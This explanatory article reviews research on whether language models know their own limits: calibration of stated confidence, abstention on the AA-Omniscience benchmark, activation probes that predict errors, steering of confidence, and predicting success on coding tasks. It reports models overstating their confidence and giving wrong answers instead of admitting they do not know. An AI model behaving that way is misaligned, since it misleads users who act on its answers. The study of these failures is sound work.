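Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies, two of which were about forecasting. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted American football results alongside 502 people, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted Oscar winners alongside 106 people. Errors in overall confidence were mostly small. In football, the people were slightly underconfident and ChatGPT was well calibrated, while Bard estimated it would get 66% of games right and got 57%. For the Oscars, Gemini's average estimate of its own accuracy was exactly right.

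In the other three studies, participants estimated their total score both before and after the main round. They identified quick sketches, answered popular culture trivia, or answered questions about an unnamed university whose data was not online. They saw the right answers only in a short practice round. Each cell below gives the average prediction, the actual score and the estimate afterwards.

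| | Sketches (out of 20) | Popular culture (out of 22) | University (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 / 12.4 / 12.9 | 11.2 / 11.5 / 9.7 | 18.0 / 15.5 / 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 / 12.5 / 16.1 | 17.1 / 13.8 / 17.2 | 22.7 / 16.3 / 22.9 |
| Gemini | 10.0 / 0.9 / 14.4 | 14.8 / 9.8 / 16.5 | 17.8 / 16.7 / 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 14.1 / 16.2 / 15.1 | 18.9 / 19.3 / 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 14.8 / 13.2 / 13.7 | 18.0 / 14.1 / 17.5 |

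Gemini recognised about one of the 20 sketches and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. ChatGPT also became more overconfident after the task, while the human participants' estimates became more accurate. Cash and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn from doing a task and most models don't.

The contrast holds, with exceptions. People's estimates clearly improved only on the sketches. On popular culture, they became so pessimistic that they expected to do worse than chance. Claude Haiku's estimates improved in both of its studies, and Claude Sonnet's improved in one of two.

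People were not generally better than the models at telling which of their own answers were right, either. On the sketches, the AUROC was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini. Gemini was very overconfident but still tended to give higher confidence to the sketches it recognised, though it recognised so few that its figure is uncertain. On both sets of trivia, people and models mostly scored close to chance, and the highest score was Claude Sonnet's 0.65 on popular culture.

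The chatbots were the free versions available between late 2023 and March 2025. The sketch study used ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the trivia studies used ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and Claude Haiku 3.5. Newer models have replaced all of them. Repeated runs of one chatbot resemble each other much more than 100 different people do, so the results are stronger evidence about these versions than about language models in general.

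### How much does the prompt matter?

Small changes in a prompt's wording seem to have little effect on stated confidence. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two different ways on 100 questions, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *I-CALM* (2026) found similar stability when it paraphrased a prompt for GPT-4o mini. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence was also fairly stable, but less so for smaller models and for prompts that used verbal scales. A high correlation does not rule out a change in the overall level, because the correlation would still be 1 if a new wording raised every number by ten points.

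The choice of scale matters more. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 gave slightly better discrimination than one from 0 to 100 in every model they tested. For GPT-5.2, their version of meta-d′, the measure from psychology, rose from 1.84 on the 0 to 100 scale to 1.92 on the 0 to 20 scale. Discrimination got clearly worse when they told models to use a scale from 60 to 100, because the models kept choosing numbers near the top instead of using the whole range. Even on a scale from 0 to 73, most replies were multiples of five. The models seem to choose a number like 95 partly because it is a customary reply, and only partly for its position on the scale they were given.

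Kim and Kang tested what affects a model's stated confidence by replacing its answer with another one and asking for the probability again. On average, the model gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs it gave the correct answer less. On trivia questions, using the standard form of a correct answer instead of another name for the same thing raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much.

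This result is compatible with the AUROC of 0.70 that the same models achieved on their own answers. AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a model can do fairly well by stating lower confidence on questions that look difficult. The swapped answers removed that clue, and the models' confidence then differed little between right and wrong answers. The models did give low confidence, 0.18 on average, to absurd answers, such as the answer to a different question. For these small models, stated confidence therefore seems to be mostly a judgement about the question, with a rough check that the answer is of the right kind.

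### Does a model act on the number it states?

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether the confidence a model states is connected to anything else it does. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence. Then, in a separate prompt that it had no warning of, it saw its answer and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

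Across four chat models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, stated confidence predicted poorly whether the answer was right, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. It was usually much better at predicting whether the model would stand by the answer, with an AUROC typically 0.20 higher for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Token probabilities predicted the two outcomes about equally well. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in their stated confidence.

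Stated confidence might be a noisy estimate of correctness, with the model withdrawing any answer whose confidence falls below some cutoff. It would then predict withdrawals better than it predicts correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted withdrawals but had almost no relation to correctness. For a user who can see the token probabilities, the stated number would mainly add information about what the model will do next. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal of accuracy inside the model that was almost unrelated to the signal behind stated confidence.

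A model that used its confidence sensibly would also take the stakes into account. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. With confidence $c$, answering has an expected score of $c - \lambda(1-c)$, so a model should answer only if

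$$c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. With a penalty of 10 points it needs 91%, and with 100 points it needs 99%.

The ten models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of only 51% when the penalty was 10 or more. Its choices agreed with the rule above 19% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference to any of them.

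Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the stated number might not be the model's real estimate. A higher hidden estimate could justify answering, but an estimate that high would have been badly mistaken, because the models got most of these questions wrong and lost heavily by answering.

These results are compatible with Kumaran's, because a model's stated confidence can indicate which answers it is most likely to withdraw even if the model doesn't become more cautious when mistakes carry a larger penalty. Barkan, Black and Sourbut found a closer link between estimates and choices when the models decided which tasks to accept. When Wang and colleagues had outside software apply the rule for answering questions, using the models' own stated confidence, all ten models lost fewer points on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5-nano's losses almost disappeared, so its confidence had been informative enough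 to avoid most of them, even though it had kept answering.

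## Do models decline to answer when they do not know?

Some models usually decline, and others usually guess. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, Google's Gemini 4 models rarely give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets many more questions right, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the rest instead of declining.

Abstention shows self-knowledge through behaviour, because the model has to decide whether it is sure enough to answer. If it mostly declines questions it would have got wrong, it can tell its likely successes from its likely failures, regardless of how confident it would say it was if asked.

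Most tests count only right answers, so a model's accuracy doesn't show whether it declined the other questions or got them wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and Grok 4 each got 39% of questions right. Grok 4 declined more often, so it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 49% for GPT-5.

### How AA-Omniscience works

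Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched the test in November 2025. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, mathematics, software and other engineering, the humanities and the social sciences. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed any that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one document. One question asks for the 2020 Privy Council case that addressed remoteness of damage in contract law.

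Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The prompt asks for the answer alone, and tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. Another language model then puts each reply into one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
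| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| Not certain without checking a table | Not attempted |

If a model says it doesn't know but still names some candidates, the grader marks the reply as not attempted, even if one of the candidates is right. Refusals and empty replies get the same grade, so a model may receive it for reasons other than ignorance. On ConfidenceBench, for example, some models declined questions on copyright grounds.

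If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted replies, the three main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and counts partial answers and abstentions as zero. It runs from −100 to 100. Under this scoring, a model should answer whenever it is at least 50% confident, the same rule Wang and colleagues used.

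The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, including those where the model declined to answer. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong, and never declines, therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only a tenth of its answers are false.

Jackson and colleagues point out a weakness in the net score. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of the 36 models at launch. Even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. One remedy they suggest is to deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. Answering would then raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence was above one third, rather than one half.

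### The October 2026 revision

Artificial Analysis (2026) released a revised version, AA-Omniscience v1.1, in October 2026, with 3,000 questions covering the same number of topics as the first version. It removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with the 600 it had published from the first version. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors. Net scores fell by a mean of 2 points and a median of 0.6.

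Some models changed more than that. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% on the original questions. On the revised questions, its accuracy was about 48%, but its hallucination rate fell to 4%. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

The corrections may explain part of the difference. An incorrect answer key penalizes models for giving the true answer, and these cases make up a larger share of a model's errors when it makes few. The grading model has also changed since launch, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna. Hallucination rates from the two versions are not directly comparable.

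### Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. These two figures are enough to estimate its hallucination rate. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its replies were wrong:

$$79 - 67 = 12$$

The remaining 9% were partial answers or not attempted. Wrong answers were therefore 12 of the 21 points that were not correct:

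$$\frac{12}{21} \approx 57\%$$

Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, both 4%. (The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.) Google's models used to guess much more, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro.

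Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) allows a fuller comparison because it includes results for both Gemini models at high effort. The table shows what happens on 100 typical questions. Figures marked "~" are approximate because they are derived from rounded ones, and rows may not add up to 100.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong | Net score |
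|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79 | ~12 | ~9 | ~57% | ~87% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort) | ~65 | ~17 | ~17 | 50% | ~79% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | ~5 | ~37 | 11% | ~93% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | ~48 | ~2 | ~50 | 4% | ~96% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 gives about six times as many wrong answers as Argon, but its hallucination rate is about 14 times as high. This is because the rate divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, and Fable 5.2 has far fewer of those.

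Which model is more useful depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ times as much as a right answer is worth, the scores on 100 questions are roughly

$$\text{Fable 5.2: } 79 - 12\lambda \qquad \text{Argon: } 48 - 2\lambda$$

The two models score equally when $\lambda$ is about 3. Fable 5.2 would be the better choice for someone who can easily check its answers. But if the user would act on the answers unchecked, and an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, Argon would be better, scoring 28 to Fable 5.2's −41.

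This comparison assumes that both models would answer the same questions whatever the stakes. A user could ask Fable 5.2 to be more cautious, though the models Wang and colleagues tested hardly changed their behaviour when the penalty rose.

### Caution or self-knowledge?

A model that often declines to answer may recognise which questions it would get wrong, or it may tend to decline any question. Its hallucination rate is low in both cases.

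Suppose a model with perfectly calibrated confidence faces 100 questions. It is 95% sure of its answer on 60 of them, 70% sure on 20, and 20% sure on the last 20. If it answered them all, it would get 75 right. The table shows what happens under four policies for when to answer.

| | Answers everything | Answers if at least 50% sure | Answers if at least 90% sure | Answers 8 questions chosen at random |
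|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75 | 71 | 57 | 6 |
| Wrong | 25 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Declined | 0 | 20 | 40 | 92 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 31% | 7% | 2% |
| Net score | 50 | 62 | 54 | 4 |
| Accuracy on the questions it answers | 75% | 89% | 95% | 75% |
| Accuracy on the questions it declines, if made to answer | none declined | 20% | 45% | 75% |

The random policy has the lowest hallucination rate, although it does not use the model's self-knowledge. The two policies in the middle use the same confidence estimates and differ only in their cutoff, yet one has more than four times the hallucination rate of the other.

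AA-Omniscience leaves this cutoff to the model. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better, and it doesn't mention the one-point penalty. Developers may have trained their models to interpret such an instruction differently. Some of the gap between Fable 5.2 and Argon, 57% against 4%, could therefore come from how sure each model needs to be before it answers, so the gap isn't a direct measure of how well each one knows its limits.

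A low hallucination rate can mean little, because a program that always printed "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. In an earlier ranking on the original questions of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. In the December ranking on the revised questions, LFM3-1.7B came third with 8%, just behind the two Gemini models. Models this small can recall few specialist facts, so they can only reach such rates by declining almost everything, which is sensible for a model that knows very little.

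The net score penalises a model for declining questions it could have answered, but it combines knowledge and caution in one number, so models that differ in both can score about the same. Artificial Analysis reported that Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra scored 43 on the original questions. Argon was right on 50% of questions and Astra on 63%, but Astra also gave more wrong answers, which almost cancelled out its extra right ones.

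It would be better evidence of self-knowledge if a model were highly accurate on the questions it chose to answer and much less accurate on the ones it declined. The last two rows of the table above show this pattern for the two policies that use the model's confidence, but not for the random one. To measure it, researchers would have to ask the model the declined questions again and require an answer. AA-Omniscience doesn't include this step, but its results allow a rough check.

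Argon passes this check comfortably. It was right on about 96% of the questions where it gave a definite answer, and it declined or partly answered about 50 in every 100. If it knew as much as Fable 5.2 and could have got 79 right in total, it would have got 31 of those 50 right, or 62%, which is still far below 96%. If Argon had declined questions at random, it could have got about 96% of the whole test right, well above the best result so far. It therefore seems to decline mostly questions that it finds harder, though it probably knows the answers to some of them.

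The same check is inconclusive for Fable 5.2 because it declined only 9 questions in every 100. It was right on about 87% of the questions where it gave a definite answer. If it could have got 87% of the declined questions right too, its total would have been about 87 out of 100, which is not implausible for the model with the highest score. It may well have declined the harder questions, but these figures aren't enough to confirm that. On about 12 questions in every 100, it gave a wrong answer when it could have said that it didn't know.

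A model that gives a wrong answer of this kind may have had no sign of its mistake, or it may have been uncertain and answered anyway, since a reply that contains only an answer can't express uncertainty.

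## Do models hold information about their own errors that they do not report?

To some extent, they do. Before a model writes anything, researchers can often predict from its internal activations whether its answer will be right. These predictions are usually more accurate than the model's stated confidence. Most of this information seems to be about how hard a question is for language models in general, and only a small part seems specific to the model.

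### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. To build a probe that predicts success from these lists, researchers:

1. Give the model a question and record the activations at its last token, before the model produces any of its answer.
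2. Let the model answer, and label the question by whether the answer was right.
3. Repeat this for many questions and fit a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.
4. Test the classifier on questions they held back.

A more complex classifier might predict better, but if a linear one works, the information is present in a simple form that the model's later layers could also use.

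Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an especially simple classifier. They averaged the activations for all the questions a model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

This gives a direction, $w$, that points from the wrong answers towards the right ones. If $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages, a new question with activations $h$ gets the score

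$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (4, 1) for right answers and (1, −3) for wrong ones. The direction is then (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, −1). A question with activations (5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (2.5, 2), so its score is (2.5 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 3.1. The score is positive, so the question looks more like those the model gets right. Such scores can show discrimination but not calibration, because they are not probabilities.

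The researchers used trivia questions to find a direction for each of six models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then tested each direction on other kinds of questions, such as which country Hungerford is in and what year Thabo Mbeki was born. They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a "text predictor", which learned from the same trivia results but saw only an embedding of each question from a separate OpenAI model. The table shows the average AUROC across the six models.

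| | Probe | Text predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text predictor did slightly better than the probe on trivia, but the probe did better on most of the other questions, which suggests that it relied less on clues specific to the trivia set. None of the methods worked well on the word problems. On simple arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.835.

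Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt required an answer in a set format. These questions tended to score even lower than those the models answered wrongly. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's scored highest.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

A probe might simply detect questions that anyone would find hard. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested this with problems from a US school mathematics competition that had difficulty ratings based on students' results. They trained one set of probes to predict those ratings and another to predict how often a model solved each problem over repeated attempts. For comparison, they also made both predictions from the words in the problem.

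The table shows the rank correlation between each prediction and the true order of the problems. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b, low | gpt-oss-20b, medium | gpt-oss-20b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students, from activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for students, from words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
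| Model's success rate, from activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, from words | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The model's activations predicted difficulty for students better than difficulty for the model itself. At every reasoning setting, probes trained on gpt-oss-20b's own results predicted its failures better than the student ratings did. Their predictions matched the student ratings less closely as the model reasoned more.

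More reasoning also made success harder to predict. On three other sets of maths problems, going from low to high reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the average AUROC of the linear probes fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, but on the competition problems a similar probe did much worse than the linear one. Measurement may explain part of the decline in the table, because the researchers made only five attempts per problem with gpt-oss-20b, and a model that solves most problems leaves little variation to predict.

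It is also plausible that activations recorded before a long piece of reasoning contain little information about how that reasoning will turn out. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reported that probes trained on reasoning models' activations to check the models' work reached AUROCs above 0.7 on questions like those used in training, and over 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

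### Is this self-knowledge?

Lugoloobi and colleagues say their probes detect how difficult a problem is for a particular model, but they trained the probes on that model's successes and failures. The probes could have learned that the model does badly on geometry, for example, and then only needed to recognise geometry problems, which any system that can read could do.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well such clues predict a model's errors. To predict which questions Llama 3 8B would get wrong, they used a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which stored almost no facts and had no access to Llama's activations. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six sets of questions.

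Seo and colleagues identified several shortcuts that could explain this. Llama did much better on some subjects than on others. Some questions offered two options, so a guess had an even chance of being right. Some answer keys were incomplete, so the grading counted true answers as errors. For example, one key listed only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field. A predictor could learn which topics had this problem.

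They then trained and tested on factual questions about different subjects, which removed one shortcut. The small encoder's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and the AUROC of a probe on Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Most of the probe's original performance was therefore available from the question alone. But the probe's lead over the encoder grew from 6 to 13 points, which is hard to explain if the probe had been using only the subject.

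A small encoder is a weak baseline, though. It can detect that a question is about history, but a larger model also encodes some information about how obscure the event is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, therefore used other language models for comparison. For example, to predict whether Llama would answer correctly, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on the activations of Qwen and Gemma models given the same question. If Llama's activations hold relevant information that the other models' activations lack, the first probe should predict more accurately.

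On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations usually didn't predict its success better than another model's did. Gemma's activations were often the best predictor of whether the other models would succeed. But the models got the same questions right and wrong about 80% of the time on factual material and 75% of the time in maths, so a sign that Gemma will succeed is also a fairly good sign that Llama will.

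The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the probe on a model's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was small, about 5% of the gap between the best rival probe and a perfect score. It was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as might be expected if it came from the model retrieving a fact. There was no advantage on maths questions.

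This is the strongest evidence here that activations contain information specific to the model. The practical value of that information may be even smaller than 5% suggests, because the test puts the rival probes at a disadvantage. It uses questions on which two models disagree, so any sign that Gemma will succeed is misleading for predicting whether Llama will. On ordinary questions, an outside model could predict a model's errors about as well as a probe on that model's activations.

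Some errors may leave no trace in a model's internal states. According to Ashuach and colleagues, 2025 work by Chi and colleagues found that these states look the same when a model retrieves a false association as when it retrieves a true one. If so, a probe could not detect a falsehood that the model has learned as firmly as a fact.

### A familiar name can trigger a false answer

Probes show that a model's activations contain information, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Do I Know This Entity?* identified directions in a model's activations that mark whether it recognises a person or thing, such as an athlete. Adding to the activations along these directions could make the model refuse questions about athletes it knew, or invent facts about unknown athletes when it would otherwise have declined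 to answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a similar signal affects Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers. By default, a group of internal features leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. Features that represent known entities can suppress this default. They become active when a user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, so the model answers. "Michael Batkin" is an unknown name, so the default stays on and the model declines to answer.

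Anthropic tested this by activating the features for a known answer in the Batkin case. The model then answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any interference. If the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person, the known-entity features may still switch off the default, and the model then produces a plausible answer. For example, a user might ask for the title of a well-known scientist's first paper. The mechanism responds to the scientist's familiar name, even though the model may not have learned the title.

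Familiarity is therefore a useful but crude guide to what the model knows. It may also explain much of what probes detect. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, probes kept a substantial part of their ability to predict success. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so other mechanisms may also affect whether the model answers.

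### Stated confidence follows a different signal

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* examined why a model's stated confidence doesn't better reflect the information in its activations. The study tested three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts asked the model to solve a problem, rate its chance of solving it, or do both.

One probe used activations from the prompts that asked only for a solution. It predicted how often the model would get each question right over 50 attempts, and explained up to 55% of the variation in that rate on held-out questions. Another probe, using the prompts that asked only for a rating, explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

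The study then compared the directions that the two probes had found in Qwen2.5-7B. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Random directions among thousands of activations are also nearly perpendicular, so this is about what we would expect if the two signals were unrelated. A broader comparison, with ten directions for each signal, gave average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected by chance.

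The result depends somewhat on the method. When the study found the directions by subtracting averages, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did, the similarity reached +0.26 for prompts that asked only for a rating and fell as low as −0.63 for prompts that asked for a rating and a solution together. Combining the two tasks may therefore make stated confidence a worse predictor of success.

The researchers also tried to correct the stated confidence by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text. They found the direction by prompting a model to express different levels of confidence about the same question, then subtracting the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence. Adding more of this direction raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. On maths problems, steering moved Llama's average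 from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as 86%.

For each new problem, the accuracy probe estimated the model's chance of success. The researchers then steered the model by the amount that would, on average, make its stated confidence match that estimate. The table gives the results on maths problems. The Brier score here compares confidence with the share of attempts that succeeded, so it isn't comparable with scores based on single answers.

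| | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Brier score, unsteered | Brier score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

Steering cut the calibration error to between a tenth and a third of its original size. The study somewhat overstates this result when it concludes that the models have the knowledge and only fail to express it. The improved numbers came from a probe that the researchers had trained on the model's past results and rescaled on further questions, and steering only made the model write them out. A user with access to the activations could read the probe directly. The probe left at least 45% of the variation in success unexplained, and the study did not check whether another model's activations would have worked as well.

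### Can models act on the information?

Animals can't report how confident they are, so researchers let them skip difficult trials and record which ones they skip. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this method for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on similar questions, then chooses whether to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's correct answers. Ackerman tested the model on all the questions beforehand to determine which ones it should pass to the teammate.

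A model could do fairly well just by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, length and human difficulty ratings. For models that returned token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After these controls, many of the models, from 2024 and 2025, were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong than ones they had got right. The effect was weak, with a correlation of at most about 0.3 between a model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer it. Token probabilities from the earlier test predicted the decisions somewhat better, with correlations of up to nearly 0.5. Some internal signal related to those probabilities may therefore influence what models do.

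Surface cues often had as much influence, and some misled the models. Several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models were reluctant to delegate at all. Ackerman suggests this may come from post-training. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

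Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman shows the model a question it has answered before, without the answer it gave, then tells it that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out the answer it would normally give and avoid it. Ackerman compared how often the model changed its answer in this test with how often it did so when told only that its earlier answer had been lost.

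Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Some may have done so by choosing more randomly. Ackerman tested whether simpler strategies could explain the increases, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed an unexplained increase on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

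## Can a model predict whether it will succeed before it starts a task?

Most models can predict somewhat better than chance which tasks they will complete, but they usually overestimate their chances of success. A prediction before the attempt matters most when failure would do serious harm, because it comes early enough to prevent it. If an agent damages a company's live database, finding out afterwards that the edit was probably wrong won't undo the damage. Even a harmless failure uses time and computing power that could have gone to another task.

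### When is a task worth attempting?

Suppose an agent gains $G$ if it succeeds at a task, loses $L$ if it fails, and gets nothing if it declines. If its chance of success is $p$, its expected profit from trying is

$$pG - (1-p)L$$

This is positive when $p(G+L)$ is greater than $L$, so the agent should accept the task if

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to answering questions, with a gain of one point. When the gain and the loss are equal, the agent should accept if its chance of success is above 50%. When the loss is four times the gain, its chance must be above 80%.

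An agent that overestimates its chances will accept tasks it should decline. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) works out the effect for an agent that can act alone or hand a decision to a person. Suppose handing over a decision costs $10 of the person's time and a mistake costs $100. The agent should act alone only if it is at least 90% sure of being right, because at 90% the expected cost of a mistake is also $10. If it overestimates every probability by 20 points, it will act whenever its real chance of being right is at least 70%. At 70%, acting alone has an expected cost of $30, three times the cost of handing over the decision.

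### Predicting success on Python tasks

Barkan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested how well models predict their own success on 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench. Each task describes a Python function, and the model has to write code that passes a set of tests. The researchers first asked each model how likely it was to solve the task in a single attempt, and told it not to solve the task yet. To give it a reason to be careful, they warned it that failing later would be a very serious mistake. They then asked it to write the code in a separate prompt.

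Every model tested from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance, as measured by AUROC, at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were less overconfident and seemed to make this distinction better. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

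Some of these models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, can reason privately before they reply. Barkan and colleagues switched this off so that a model couldn't solve the task first and then report its confidence in a finished solution. The results therefore don't show how well these models predict their success when they can think about a task first.

Switching off reasoning may also have made some models look more overconfident than they were. In this experiment, the models weren't told they would have to write the code without reasoning, so a high estimate might have been a fair prediction of what they could do with reasoning on. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models that had no reasoning mode were overconfident too.

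The AUROC results are hard to interpret because the experiment included no comparison with people. Descriptions of easy and hard BigCodeBench tasks may look so alike that even a programmer with excellent self-knowledge would struggle to predict which ones they would fail.

### Nine contracts in a row

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models could learn from their failures and make better decisions. Each model played a software contractor that received nine offers, one after another, each for a BigCodeBench task. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and gained one dollar for a correct solution or lost one dollar for an incorrect one. It then saw the result and its total profit, and earlier contracts stayed in its context. The researchers also instructed it to treat any contract it had accepted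 and failed as a sign of overconfidence.

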